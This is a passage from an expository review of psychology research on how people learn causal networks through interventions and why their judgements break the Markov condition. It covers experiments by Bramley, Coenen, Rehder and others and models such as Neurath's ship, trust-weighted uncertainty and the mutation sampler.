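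Earlier studies of how people choose interventions had allowed only one intervention, on one variable, in systems with little randomness. Bramley and colleagues gave people a longer and noisier task. The 79 participants in the first experiment, recruited online, saw three grey circles with no cover story. On each test they could fix any circles on or off and leave the rest free, which gave 27 possible interventions. They then saw which free circles lit up. The causal strength was .8 and the background rate .1, as in the clinic. Participants read these figures and tried out sample circles until they had seen both probabilities in action.

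Each person worked on five networks: a single arrow, a chain, a common cause, a common effect and a full network. They had 12 tests for each network and could draw or change arrows after every test. After the last test, they had to give a final answer for all three pairs of circles. They earned a dollar plus 20 cents for each correct pair out of 15.

Participants got 9.0 pairs right on average, compared with 5 expected from guessing, and identified 34% of the networks completely. Their scores fell into two groups, one near chance and one near the maximum, which suggested that some people had not understood the task. A second experiment with 60 new participants added a button that brought up the instructions. Average scores rose to 11.1 for the half who had only the button, and to 12.1 for the half who also saw a picture of every past test and its result. This difference was not statistically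 significant, but those with the record finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 24 for the others.

People chose their tests well. An ideal learner could have scored 13.1 from the outcomes that participants produced in the first experiment. Simulated learners that chose every test by one of the three measures averaged between 14.1 and 14.6. Participants therefore lost little more than a point through their choice of tests, but about four through poor use of the results.

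Three quarters of participants' tests were simple ones, with a single circle switched on, though only 3 of the 27 possible interventions are of this kind. Controlled tests made up 7% of participants' tests, compared with at least 30% for the simulated learners. Both groups used more controlled tests as they went on, and participants who used more of them scored higher.

To infer people's goals, the researchers fitted three models to each participant, one per measure. Each model assumed that the participant updated perfectly but chose with some randomness. The information-gain model fitted 117 of the 139 participants best, including nearly all the high scorers. The researchers call these people "scholars" because they acted to reduce their uncertainty even though they were paid for correct answers. Models that assumed people looked two tests ahead fitted worse than models that assumed they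 looked one ahead, so there was no sign that people planned a sequence of tests.

### Forgetting evidence and keeping hypotheses

These models assumed perfect updating, which the scores had already shown to be wrong. Bramley and colleagues therefore added two parameters. The first, γ, is for forgetting. Before each update, the model mixes the learner's current probabilities with a flat distribution over all m networks:

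P(g | q, o) ∝ P(o | q, g) × [(1 − γ) × P(g) + γ / m].

The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. With γ = 0 the learner forgets nothing, and with γ = 1 they start afresh at every test. Because the mixing happens each time, a test's influence fades as later ones follow.

The second parameter, η, is for conservatism. It multiplies the probability of every network that is consistent with the arrows the learner has already drawn:

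P*(g | q, o) = η^I(g) × P(g | q, o) / Σ η^I(g′) × P(g′ | q, o),

where I(g) is 1 if the network fits the drawn arrows and 0 if it doesn't. A value of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and any higher value favours what the learner has drawn. The model uses P* when the learner draws arrows and chooses the next test, then discards it. The probabilities carried forward to the next update are the ones without the conservative distortion.

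Adding both parameters improved the information-gain model far more than adding either one alone. The scores below use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

| Information-gain model | BIC |
|---|---|
| Perfect updating | 75,236 |
| Conservatism only | 68,190 |
| Forgetting only | 64,039 |
| Forgetting and conservatism | 54,757 |

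The last model was the best of 21 models for 103 of the 139 participants. Its median estimate of γ was .81, so the typical participant carried forward only about a fifth of what they had learned. Its median estimate of η was about 10.

In the clinic example, these two faults can offset each other. With γ = .81, the doctors finish the three tests with probabilities of .55 for the chain, .05 for the common cause and .40 for the full network, while the ideal learner has .79, .02 and .19. They have nearly forgotten the second test, the one that counted against the full network. But suppose they had drawn the chain on a whiteboard after the second test, when it was clearly ahead. They no longer remember why they drew it, but they can reasonably assume they had a good reason and treat the drawing as a summary of the forgotten evidence. If they therefore multiply the chain's probability by 3 and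 renormalize, it rises from .55 to .78, almost exactly the ideal value.

How well the offset works depends on the drawing and the size of η. With η = 10 the chain would reach .92, which is too high. If the doctors had drawn the full network by mistake, η = 10 would give it .87, although the evidence supports .19.

Bramley and colleagues found that more forgetful participants were also more conservative (a rank correlation of .43), as expected if sticking to a hypothesis compensates for forgetting. But participants who were more conservative or more forgetful scored lower, so the correlation doesn't show that conservatism helped. Testing that would require comparing equally forgetful people who differ in conservatism.

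"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word. Some participants could see a record of all their tests and so didn't have to remember them, but 29 of the 30 were still better described by a model with γ. The researchers conclude that γ measures a tendency to give recent evidence too much weight, whether or not the older evidence is still available.

The conservatism could instead reflect a lack of effort. The arrows participants drew stayed on the screen from one test to the next, and nobody had to change them, so a participant who didn't bother to redraw the network would look like one who still believed in it.

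### Neurath's ship

Later experiments ruled out this alternative. Bramley, Dayan and Lagnado (2015), in *Staying afloat on Neurath's boat*, paid 150 people according to their answers at randomly chosen moments, so every intermediate drawing could affect their payment. Participants changed 0.94 arrows per test on average, whereas an ideal learner who saw the same outcomes would have changed 1.78.

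Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, went further and wiped some students' drawings from the screen after each test. Among 111 students at University College London, those who kept their drawings changed 0.73 arrows per test and those who had to redraw everything changed 1.02. Some of the apparent conservatism therefore came from students leaving the existing drawing as it was. But even those who redrew everything changed fewer arrows than a simulated learner that drew a new network each time, at random in proportion to the ideal probabilities, which would have changed 1.86.

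The two earlier parameters describe this behaviour, but the model still needs a probability for each of the 29,281 networks, more than anyone can hold in mind. In the 2017 model, the learner instead has a single network in mind and changes it in small steps. The model's name comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, replacing one plank at a time while the rest keeps them afloat.

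1. The learner sees the result of a test and adds it to the results collected since they last changed their network.
2. They pick one pair of variables and reconsider it. There can be an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or none. They leave every other arrow as it is and choose among these options according to how well each accounts for the recent results.
3. They repeat the second step a few times. The number of repetitions varies from test to test around a personal average, λ, and can be zero.
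4. They adopt the network they end up with. If it differs from the old one, they forget the collected results and start collecting again.

A further parameter, ω, sets how strictly the learner prefers the best option in the second step. With ω = 1 they choose each option in proportion to its probability, with a very high ω they always take the best one, and with ω = 0 they choose at random. If R is the table of probabilities for moving from any network to any other in one step, the chance of moving from network b to network m after a test is

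P(m | b) = Σₖ (λᵏ e^−λ / k!) × [Rᵏ] from b to m.

The first factor is the chance of taking exactly k steps, and the second is the chance that k steps lead from b to m. With λ = 1.5, the learner reconsiders no pairs after 22% of tests, one pair after 33%, and two or more after the rest.

Suppose that the doctors hold the chain and have just seen a volunteer cough after receiving both the virus and the drug that blocks inflammation. If they remember only this result and reconsider the link between virus and cough, the probability of the cough is .1 without an arrow from virus to cough and .82 with one. An arrow from cough to virus would create a loop, which the model forbids. With ω = 1 they add the arrow with probability .82 / .92 = .89, which gives them the full network. An ideal learner who remembered the three earlier tests would give the full network a probability of only .62. But if the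 doctors reconsider some other pair, or none, they keep the chain. The model thus reproduces both tendencies found in 2015. People often ignore a result, and when they do respond to it, they neglect earlier results.

It also implies a mistake that the ideal learner never makes. If the doctors reconsider the link between virus and inflammation, the latest test can't help them, because they set both variables themselves. All three options are then equally good, so they may drop a correct arrow by chance.

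Bramley and colleagues fitted this model and five others to data from 370 people: the 139 from 2015, the 111 London students, and 120 recruited online who worked on networks of three and four variables. One rival, the simple endorser, draws an arrow from whatever the learner switched on to everything that then lit up, and removes arrows to whatever stayed dark. Another, called "win-stay, lose-sample", keeps the current network unless the latest result is surprising under it, in which case it samples a new one from the ideal learner's probabilities.

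| Model | BIC | People it describes best |
|---|---|---|
| Neurath's ship | 93,381 | 85 |
| Simple endorser | 94,326 | 80 |
| Win-stay, lose-sample | 97,643 | 102 |
| Random changes to single arrows | 101,837 | 70 |
| Ideal learner with noisy choices | 120,719 | 29 |
| Guessing | 149,313 | 4 |

The ideal learner fits far worse than the three models in which people hold one hypothesis at a time. Those three are much closer to each other. Neurath's ship has the best total fit, but win-stay, lose-sample fits more individuals, and the simple endorser did best among the London students. The 70 people whose changes looked random are hard to classify, because the fitting procedure often classified simulated Neurath's ship learners as making random changes, especially with only three variables. The 2017 comparison left out the 2015 model with forgetting and conservatism, so although it shows that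 people are not ideal learners with noisy choices, it does not show that they lack probabilities for many networks.

The London students' predictions also support the idea that learners hold a single hypothesis. Before seeing each result, the students predicted which circles would light up. Their predictions matched the network they had just drawn better than they matched an average over all networks weighted by the evidence. The difference was reliable but small.

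It is unclear whether conservative learners do better or worse. In the 2015 study the more conservative participants scored lower, while in 2017 those who changed fewer arrows scored higher. Among the 120 online participants, people scoring clearly above chance changed 0.85 arrows per test on the three-variable problems, and the rest changed 1.3. The two results are compatible, because people who answer at random change many arrows and score badly. The 2017 difference therefore reflects how attentive participants were as much as how cautious they were.

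### Tests that confirm a hypothesis

A learner with only one network in mind might be expected to choose tests that the network should pass. Psychologists who study how people discover rules have long reported a tendency of this kind, the positive test strategy. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, defined a version for causal networks. A variable scores highly if switching it on should set off a large share of the arrows in at least one of the candidate networks:

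score = the largest value, over the candidates, of (arrows leading on from the variable, directly or indirectly) / (all arrows in the network).

To see how this differs from information gain, suppose a learner must decide between the chain X→Y→Z and the common cause Y←X→Z, with strengths of .8 and no background causes. Switching on X can set off every arrow in both networks, so it scores 1. Switching on Y can set off only one of the two arrows in the chain and none in the common cause, so it scores .5. But under both networks, switching on X will usually turn everything on, whereas switching on Y can turn on Z only if the chain is correct. The expected information gain is therefore .12 bits for X and .61 bits for Y. A learner who wants to see their hypothesis succeed would choose X, the less informative test.

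Coenen and colleagues showed 105 people recruited online a series of computer chips with three components, each with two possible wiring diagrams that stayed in view. Participants could switch on one component at a time, as many times as they liked, but each test reduced a possible bonus. They usually made only one or two tests, and they chose the right diagram 87% of the time. Neither strategy alone could explain which component they switched on first, but a weighted mixture of the two could, and most people fell between the two extremes. Those closer to information gain chose the right diagram more often.

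In this experiment, the positive test strategy was only slightly less accurate than information gain. An ideal learner would have been right 85% of the time after a single positive test, against 92% with information gain. A second experiment, with 122 people, made the difference larger for half of them. Their first 20 problems were ones where a positive test led an ideal learner to the right answer only 62% of the time, against 91% for the most informative test. For the other half, the two strategies worked about equally well. Everyone then did the same 20 problems from the first experiment, and the people who had met the difficult problems chose more informative tests. *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2015), the fuller report of this work, adds a third experiment in which time pressure moved people back towards positive tests. Coenen and colleagues conclude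 that people trade accuracy against effort and that neither strategy is a fixed habit.

*Causal Information-Seeking Strategies Change Across Childhood and Adolescence* used similar chips with participants aged 7 to 25 and found that choosing tests to tell two networks apart became more common with age through early adolescence.

These results fit poorly with the 2015 finding that most people are scholars. One reason is that the two tasks differ in how far the strategies conflict. With three unlabelled circles and no candidates in view, switching on a single circle is both the obvious choice and, for the first few tests, the most informative. Bramley and colleagues point out in 2017 that their earlier data could not distinguish a learner who considers all the networks from one who asks a smaller question, such as "what does this circle affect?" When they compared such questions directly, about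 three quarters of participants were best described as asking one or more of them, and fewer than a fifth as trying to reduce their uncertainty about the whole network. The London students' written explanations of their choices on one problem agree with this. They often started by asking what one circle could affect, then turned to particular links, and gave more varied reasons towards the end, including checking the network they had. They also tended to switch on circles that were causes in their current network, as a positive tester would.

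### The extra arrow in a chain

Learning link by link produces an especially common error, in which people mistake a chain for the full network by adding an arrow from the first variable to the last. In the first 2015 experiment, 18 of the 79 participants made this error and 20 identified the chain correctly. In the second, where participants could refer to instructions, 20 of 60 made the error and 30 were correct.

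The simple endorser makes this mistake almost automatically. Switching on the first circle of a chain usually lights up the other two, so the learner draws an arrow from the first to each of them. Switching on the middle circle lights up the last, so the learner draws a third arrow between those two. Each inference is sensible for a single pair of variables, but together they give the wrong network. Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman found the same error in 2009 and proposed that people work out each link separately and ignore the rest of the network.

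A controlled test can prevent the error. Switching on the first circle while holding the middle one off shows whether the first can affect the last by itself, just as giving the virus and blocking inflammation does in the clinic. Participants in 2015 who used such tests were more likely to leave the extra arrow out. Neurath's ship explains why some people think of doing this. Learners who have already drawn the two arrows of the chain will see that the middle circle could carry the effect, so they have a reason to hold it off, while learners who consider the first and last circles before drawing those arrows do not. Participants might instead have taken an arrow to mean "causes, directly or not", which would make the extra arrow correct. Bramley and colleagues think this unlikely, because the instructions had shown how holding the middle circle off blocks a chain.

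People make the same error when variables change continuously instead of being either on or off. In 2020 Zachary Davis, Neil Bramley and Bob Rehder studied how people learn about such systems by watching and intervening. Participants learned a good deal, but again judged the variables pair by pair and added a direct arrow from the first variable in a chain to the last. A model of a learner who considers only pairs of variables explained their errors better than a model of one who evaluates whole networks.

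Basic causal Bayes nets leave out time, which gives real learners extra clues. If the last variable in a chain always reacts after the middle one, the delay suggests that the first variable affects it indirectly. *Causal learning from interventions and dynamics in continuous time* (2017) let participants intervene on devices, some with loops, whose parts affected each other after a delay. Their judgements fitted rules of thumb in which a learner builds and tests one hypothesis as events unfold, much as in the Neurath's ship account. In *Active Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Time* (2023), learners did best when their interventions produced evidence that was both informative and easy to interpret, and they chose the timing and targets of their interventions accordingly. People therefore seem to allow for their own limits when they gather evidence, even if they get somewhat less information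 as a result.

Someone who learns a chain with this extra arrow, and then reasons correctly from it, will appear to violate the Markov condition.

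## Explanations in which people reason correctly from a different network

The Markov condition applies to whichever network a person believes in. Several psychologists have used this to defend participants who seem to break the condition after reading a correct description of the causes. They argue that participants add something to the description, or doubt it, and then reason correctly from what they believe. If so, Markov violations reflect people's beliefs about the system, not faulty reasoning.

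### A hidden condition behind two effects

Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman proposed that when an expected effect is missing, participants in experiments infer a hidden disabling condition that stops the cause from working, and expect it to stop the cause's other effects too. For example, a doctor who sees an infected patient without a rash may suspect that the patient is immune, in which case the virus won't cause a cough either.

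A causal Bayes net can represent this with one more variable. Suppose 5% of infected patients are immune, so the virus gives them no symptoms, though dust and soap still can. The virus's strength in everyone else has to rise from .8 to .84 to keep the share of infected patients who cough at 82%. If an infected patient has no rash, the probability of immunity rises from 5% to 25%, and the probability of a cough is .25 × .1 + .75 × .86 = .67. If the patient has a rash, immunity is very unlikely and the probability of a cough is .85.

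| Infected patients who are immune | Cough, given virus and rash | Cough, given virus and no rash |
|---|---|---|
| None | .82 | .82 |
| 5% | .85 | .67 |
| 10% | .89 | .50 |
| 20% | .98 | .10 |

In the last row, immunity is the only reason the virus ever fails to produce a symptom. In all four rows, 82% of infected patients cough. A person who believes that one infected patient in 20 is immune will therefore seem to commit a Markov violation of 18 points if the experimenter's network omits immunity.

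One condition can block both symptoms only if they depend on the same process. Park and Sloman (2013), in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*, used this to test the idea. In three experiments, they varied whether the links in a network shared a mechanism. For example, both links in a chain might be chemical reactions, or one might be chemical and the other physical. In a version with a machine, the lines joining the components were the same colour or different colours. Markov violations were larger when the mechanism was the same. This explains the mixed results that Derringer and Rottman list for one of the experiments, where the violation was about .2 when the links shared a mechanism and about 0 when they did not.

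This is the best evidence that people's beliefs about the network matter, because the arrows were the same in both versions. The rich-get-richer principle doesn't predict the difference, since both versions have the same number of variables. A habit of matching "high" with "high" can't explain it either. Derringer and Rottman point out that the variables in this experiment had the same two states, so participants could have matched them, but they could have done so equally well with either mechanism.

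Most experiments show people too few cases for them to learn from the data that no disabler exists. Rottman and Hastie's students saw four people in whom the middle variable of the chain was high and the first was low, and the last variable was high in three of them. That result is only 1.25 times as probable if the true proportion is .75 as it is if the proportion is .59, the students' average answer, so a student who suspected a disabler had no strong reason to drop the idea.

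A disabler explains less when the cause is absent. Immunity to the virus makes no difference to a patient without the virus, so the probability of a cough should then be .1 with or without a rash. Rehder and Burnett's participants still let a shrimp's other features influence their judgements when the cause was absent. In the online experiment by Kolvoort and colleagues, though, violations appeared reliably only when the middle variable was present, as we would expect if people assumed a disabler. Violations can also persist when the mechanisms differ. Interest rates presumably affect trade deficits and retirement savings in different ways, yet participants who read about those economies still made the error.

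### Failures of the cause and failures of the effect

In *Agents and Causes*, Ralf Mayrhofer and Michael Waldmann (2015) developed a more general version of the idea. They started from theories that describe causation as an interaction between an agent, which acts, and a patient, which the agent acts on. When a cause fails to produce its effect, people tend to blame the agent, which is often but not always the cause. For example, when a radio picks up a signal, the signal is the cause, but listeners can think of the radio as the agent.

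Mayrhofer and Waldmann therefore gave the causal Bayes net separate sources of failure for causes and for effects. A failure on the cause's side affects all its effects at once, as immunity does in the clinic, while a failure on an effect's side affects only that effect. If a broken transmitter is the only thing that can go wrong, one silent radio is good evidence that the others will be silent. If each radio can break down independently, one silent radio is no evidence about the rest once the listener knows the station is broadcasting. The first row of the immunity table corresponds to failures entirely on the effects' side, and the last row to failures entirely on the cause's side.

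One test of this explanation used stories about aliens who share thoughts. One alien's thought causes the same thought in several others, so every version has the same common-cause network. In some versions the first alien sends its thoughts to the others, which makes the cause the agent. In the rest, they read the first alien's mind, which makes the effects the agents. Participants judged whether one of the other aliens had the thought, given that the first alien had it and that another did or did not. Markov violations were larger when the first alien was the sender, although only people's assumptions about what might go wrong had changed. The size of the violations also depended on the type of network and the kind of variable.

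The same explanation doesn't work for a simple chain. Each cause in a chain has only one direct effect, so a failure on the cause's side has no other effect to disrupt. If the virus inflames the airways and the inflammation causes the cough, a failure of the first link doesn't change the chance that the second will fail. To explain violations in chains, a researcher has to assume that both links share something, such as a patient's general resistance. Rehder's five-variable network needs a similar assumption, because job mobility and income taxes influenced students' estimates of each other even when the students knew all three variables between them.

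### Doubt about the network

In the explanations above, the participant believes in a larger network than the experimenter described. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, argue that uncertainty about the network can explain apparent errors without any added variables. Experimenters who score answers against one network assume that the participant is certain of it, including its exact probabilities. A participant who is unsure whether the cause produces its effect 74% or 75% of the time does not meet that assumption.

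Participants have good reasons to doubt the network they are given. Experimenters often describe the arrows without giving any probabilities, and a few dozen cases leave the probabilities uncertain. Participants may suspect that the experimenter is mistaken or deceiving them, or think that the network holds only in some cases. For example, wings cause birds to fly, but an ostrich has wings and cannot fly, and low interest rates might reduce trade deficits in one part of the world and not in another. Marchant and colleagues add that people expect most pairs of variables to be causally unrelated until they learn otherwise, so they may not fully accept an arrow they are told about.

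People who are sure of the arrows can still violate the Markov condition if they are unsure how strong the links are. Suppose a doctor knows that the virus inflames the airways and that inflammation causes the cough, but thinks it equally likely that both links have a strength of .9 or that both have a strength of .3. The background rates are .1. If a patient has both the virus and inflammation, strong links explain this better, so their probability rises to .71. The probability of a cough is then .71 × .91 + .29 × .37 = .75. If a patient has inflammation without the virus, something else inflamed the airways, which is no evidence about the strength of either link, so the probability of a cough stays at .64.

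The virus matters only because the doctor thinks the two links are either both strong or both weak. If their strengths were unrelated, the answer would be .64 both times. Marchant and colleagues use this to explain Park and Sloman's results. People may assume that links with the same mechanism have similar strengths, and so treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. Marchant and colleagues know of no direct test of this.

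For their calculations, Marchant and colleagues used a much simpler kind of doubt. The participant considers only two networks, the one the experimenter taught and one with the same variables but no arrows. In the second network, each variable is present half the time, independently of the others, so each of the eight combinations of three variables has a probability of 1/8. If the participant's trust in the taught network is t, the probability of any combination is

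P(combination) = t × P(combination | taught network) + (1 − t) × 1/8.

The participant then works out every answer from these mixed probabilities by the ordinary laws of probability. Trust is the model's only free parameter.

With 60% trust, the clinic's answers change as follows.

| | Taught network | Rash present | Rash not mentioned | Rash absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, given the virus | .82 | .69 | .65 | .58 |
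| Cough, given no virus | .10 | .38 | .23 | .18 |

Every answer moves toward 50%, and the rash now makes a difference. A single assumption therefore yields both conservative judgement and a Markov violation.

The violation arises because the facts in the question are evidence about which network is right. The proportion of patients with both the virus and a rash is 24.6% under the taught network and 25% under the network without arrows. Seeing a patient with both therefore gives the doctor almost no evidence about which is right, and trust in the taught network stays at 60%. The proportion with the virus but no rash is 5.4% under the taught network and 25% under the other. Seeing such a patient lowers the doctor's trust to 24%, and the estimated probability of a cough moves most of the way from .82 to .5.

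A doctor who forgot this and always gave the taught network a weight of 60% would answer .6 × .82 + .4 × .5 = .69 with or without the rash. That answer is conservative but doesn't violate the Markov condition. Marchant and colleagues note that this simpler average is tempting but breaks the laws of probability.

Doubt also weakens explaining away. Among feverish patients, the probability of the virus is now .66 without the bacterium and .40 with it. The difference is 26 percentage points, compared with 44 for someone who fully trusts the network.

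### How well doubt fits people's answers

Marchant and colleagues tested the model on the answers from Kolvoort and colleagues' study of deadlines, which covered all three basic networks. A trust of .59 best fitted the group's average answers, with a typical error of .052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .115 for the taught network alone. When Marchant and colleagues fitted trust to two networks and used it to predict answers about the third, the error was .053. The model with doubt also fitted 40 of the 43 participants better than the taught network alone, even though it used the group's trust value for everyone. Beliefs about a network needn't change with a time limit, so the account also agrees with the finding that deadlines left Markov violations unchanged.

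Much of this improvement comes from conservatism alone. People's answers correlated .90 with the taught network's and .94 with the doubting model's. Judging from these correlations and the models' errors, moving every normative answer toward the middle of the scale by a fixed proportion would by itself cut the error from .115 to about .065. Doubt about the network reduces it a little further, to .052, because it also accounts for some of the Markov violations and the weak explaining away.

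But the model predicts violations that are too small when the middle variable is present. With the probabilities that participants saw and a trust of .59, it gives a violation of 7 points for the chain and the common cause, the largest it gives at any level of trust. Rottman and Hastie's students, who saw the same 32 cases, showed violations of 19 and 12 points. The model also predicts equally large violations whether the middle variable is present or absent, whereas people's were larger when it was present. Marchant and colleagues report that they can reproduce this difference by assuming that participants learned probabilities slightly different from those in the cases.

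Explaining away is harder for the model to account for. The model weakens it but never reverses it, and for these networks some explaining away remains at every level of trust above zero. With a trust of .59, the probability of one cause given the effect is .71 when the other cause is absent and .56 when it is present. But Rottman and Hastie's students did not explain away at all, and Kolvoort and colleagues' participants thought a cause somewhat more likely when the other was present.

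A trust of .59 is also surprisingly low for people who had seen data. In the chain and the common-cause network, the 32 cases are about 4,300 times as probable under the taught network as under the one without arrows. An ideal learner who began with only 1% trust would have ended with 98%. Marchant and colleagues accept that the value is low and suggest that inattention and random answers may have reduced it. They also suggest that participants believed the network in general but doubted that it applied to the particular case they were asked about. But the 32 cases were samples from the same system. If two in five of them had followed no pattern, the proportions that participants saw would already have reflected that, and participants would have had no reason to discount them again.

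### Why averaging networks breaks independence

In *Breaking the chains of independence* (2026), Chaigneau, Marchant and Rehder generalised the approach as the Bayesian Uncertainty Model. The model uses Bayesian model averaging, in which a person weighs several candidate networks by their probabilities instead of choosing one. They show mathematically that such a mixture necessarily disrupts the independence that each network has by itself. When causes are generative and independent, the mixture produces positive Markov violations and weak explaining away. To account for conservatism and negative violations, they assume that people often include an uninformative baseline network, like the one without arrows, among the candidates.

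The basic algebra is short when there are only two networks. Let w be the probability of the taught network once the doctor knows that the virus is present. Let r and c be the probabilities of a rash and a cough in an infected patient under the taught network, r′ and c′ the same probabilities under the alternative, and p the overall probability of a rash in an infected patient. If each network makes the rash and the cough independent given the virus, the Markov violation is

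P(cough | virus, rash) − P(cough | virus, no rash) = w(1 − w)(r − r′)(c − c′) / [p(1 − p)].

In the clinic, w is .47, r and c are .82, r′ and c′ are .5, and p is .65. These values give a violation of .11, which is the difference between .69 and .58 apart from rounding. The violation disappears if the doctor is certain which network is right (w is 1 or 0), or if the two networks give the same probability for at least one of the symptoms. Otherwise, the rash is evidence about which network is right, and therefore about the cough.

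The violation is positive if the taught network makes both symptoms more common than the alternative does, and negative if it makes one more common and the other less common. The negative case is how the model handles a cause that produces one effect and prevents another.

With a baseline of 50%, the same formula can predict a negative violation even when both arrows are generative. Suppose the virus also causes hair loss, but only in 20% of infected patients, and the doctor has 60% trust in the network. A rash raises the doctor's trust in the network and so lowers the estimate for hair loss, which is .32 with a rash and .43 without one. The rich-get-richer principle implies a positive violation, so an experiment with one common and one rare effect could separate the two explanations.

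The formula also applies to two causes whose effect is unknown. The clinic's germs each infect 30% of patients, and the baseline is 50%, so with 60% trust the probability of the virus is .41 with the bacterium and .36 without it. If both germs infected half of all patients, the two networks would give the same probability and there would be no violation. In Rottman and Hastie's first study, each cause was high in half the cases, and students gave almost the same answer whether the other cause was high or low, as the formula predicts. If studies of this question used different base rates, that might help explain why their results disagree.

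Doubt about the network explains the results from Rehder's five-variable network better than a shared disabler does. Suppose trust in the network is .59 and each link works as in Rottman and Hastie's chain, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The predicted violation is then 7 points for the two inner variables when the interest rate is known, and 5 points for the two outer variables when all three variables between them are known. These are close because knowing the extra variables doesn't settle which network is right. Rehder's students also showed about the same influence in both cases, although their violations were larger.

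### Descriptions, cases and what people believe

Rehder and Waldmann found that people who read a description of the causes made larger errors than people who only saw cases. An explanation based on doubt needs to account for this, but at first sight it predicts the opposite, since people should be more certain of a network that someone has described to them. Marchant, Puebla and colleagues (2024) fitted the model to these data in *Rationally uncertain*.

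This time they fitted four numbers for each participant: trust, the base rate of root causes, causal strength and the background rate. They compared this model with a version that fixed trust at 100%. The table gives the average estimates of trust and causal strength, and the typical error of each version.

| What participants received | Trust | Strength | Error with full trust | Error with doubt |
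|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect, description only | .86 | .75 | .074 | .059 |
| Common effect, description and cases | .91 | .54 | .035 | .022 |
| Common effect, cases only | .88 | .50 | .103 | .074 |
| Common cause, description only | .82 | .80 | .094 | .059 |
| Common cause, description and cases | .84 | .64 | .081 | .043 |
| Common cause, cases only | .78 | .47 | .077 | .049 |

Adding doubt improved the fit in all six groups, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, but only modestly. The correlations with people's answers were nearly the same for the two versions, .96 against .95 for the common effect and .97 against .96 for the common cause. Four parameters are also a lot when each participant answered eight types of question.

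Trust barely differs between the groups. In the common-cause experiment, it is lowest for the people who saw only cases, who made the smallest errors. Causal strength does differ, and is highest for people who read only a description. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people assume causes nearly always produce their effects unless data show otherwise. In the model, stronger causes lead to larger violations because they make the taught network and the baseline disagree more. The average estimates for the common cause imply violations of about 10 points after a description, 4 after a description with cases, and 1 or 2 after cases alone. Rehder and Waldmann found the same order, but larger violations.

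For the common effect, the average estimates predict people's judgements less well. They imply explaining away of 18, 22 and 17 points for the same three groups, but the people who saw only cases explained away the most. The calculation is rough, because individual estimates varied widely and a prediction from average estimates can differ from the average of individual predictions.

The estimates for people who saw only cases raise another difficulty. Rehder and Waldmann generated the cases with causal strengths of .83 for the common effect and .67 for the common cause, but the fitted strengths are .50 and .47. If the model is right, the people who gave the most accurate answers had learned strengths well below the true ones. It is also unclear what trust means for this group, since nobody had told them about any arrows. They might reasonably have doubted patterns they had noticed themselves,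 but that is different from doubting an experimenter's account.

### Whether the defence can fail

The defence that people reason correctly from a different network is nearly impossible to refute if there are no limits on the networks they might believe in. A three-variable network with an arrow between every pair can reproduce any probabilities, so any set of answers that obeys the laws of probability is correct under some network. To test this defence, a researcher has to specify the alternative network in advance, change people's beliefs about it independently, or look for answers that would be wrong under every network.

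Park and Sloman varied the mechanism, and Mayrhofer and Waldmann varied which variable was described as the agent. Both kept the causal graph the same, and violations of the Markov condition changed as they had predicted. These experiments show that assumptions about hidden failures affect the size of the errors, but not that these assumptions cause all the errors in other experiments, where nobody measured what participants believed about mechanisms.

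Some answers don't seem to fit any network. Rottman and Hastie's students put the probability of one cause at 59% when they knew only that the effect was high, but at about 70% when they also knew whether the other cause was low or high. The other cause must be in one of these two states, so someone who would answer about 70% in both cases should also answer about 70% before learning which it is. These figures are averages, and in principle they could come from consistent people who disagree sharply about how the causes combine and how common they are. That much disagreement is unlikely, though, because the students had all seen the same 32 cases. A simpler explanation is that they hedged when they didn't know the other cause's state.

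The two-route network that Rehder tested in 2025 is a more direct test of the uncertainty model. X influences Z through two middle variables, and the violation between those two nearly disappeared when one of the links into Z was inhibitory. Under the uncertainty model, the violation should be the same whether or not that link is inhibitory. The questions gave no information about Z, so the probabilities of its states sum to one whatever its links are, which leaves an ordinary common-cause network mixed with the same baseline. Assuming a disabler that stops X from working leads to the same incorrect prediction.

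A defender would need separate evidence that an inhibitory link makes people doubt the description in a different way or imagine different hidden conditions. Rehder had predicted the disappearance from the mutation sampler, a model in which people hold the network they were taught but consult only a few imagined cases from it.

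## Explanations from limited sampling: the mutation sampler

People can fully accept a causal network and still give wrong answers about it, because working out the right answers takes a lot of effort. According to the mutation sampler, these errors arise because people imagine only a few cases that the network could produce, starting with the most obvious ones, and answer from those. They stop before they have imagined enough cases to remove the bias from their starting point.

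### Leaky gates and dual prototypes

The model has a forerunner in Rehder's 2016 study of five-variable networks, where students let job mobility influence their estimates of income taxes even when they knew the values of all three variables in between. Rehder designed the study to choose between two descriptions of this Markov violation. In the leaky gate model, some information gets past a known variable that should block it. In the dual prototype model, people overestimate how often the variables are all present or all absent.

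Both models take the correct probability of each combination of values, multiply some of these probabilities by eᵃ, and rescale them all to sum to 1. The number a measures the bias, with a = 0 meaning no bias. The dual prototype model multiplies only the probabilities of the two combinations in which every variable in the network has the same value. The leaky gate model multiplies a combination's probability by eᵃ once for each linked trio of variables, such as a cause and its two effects, in which all three have the same value.

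With only three variables, the models are identical. If a is .75 in the clinic example, each patient with the virus and both symptoms counts as 2.1 patients, and so does each patient with none of the three. The probability of a cough given the virus and a rash rises from .82 to .91, while the probability given the virus and no rash stays at .82.

The leaky gate model predicts that in longer networks influence fades with distance, and that three known variables in a row block almost all of it. The dual prototype model predicts that distance hardly matters. In the common-cause network, distance did not affect the students' errors. Half of the students instead learned a network with the arrows reversed, in which two chains of causes led to one effect. When these students knew nothing about the effect, they rated one of its direct causes 10 points more probable if the other was present. For the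 two causes further back, the difference was 7 points, which was not reliably smaller.

The dual prototype model also fitted the students' answers best. The scores below use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters as BIC does. Lower scores are better.

| Network | Dual prototype | Leaky gate | Normative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 75.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
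| Common effect | 63.4 | 70.8 | 77.1 |

The value of a measures how much people overestimate the two prototype states, but the model doesn't explain why they do.

### Imagining one case after another

In 2020, Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, proposed a reason. Their mutation sampler rests on four principles.

1. People think about concrete cases, in which every variable is either present or absent.
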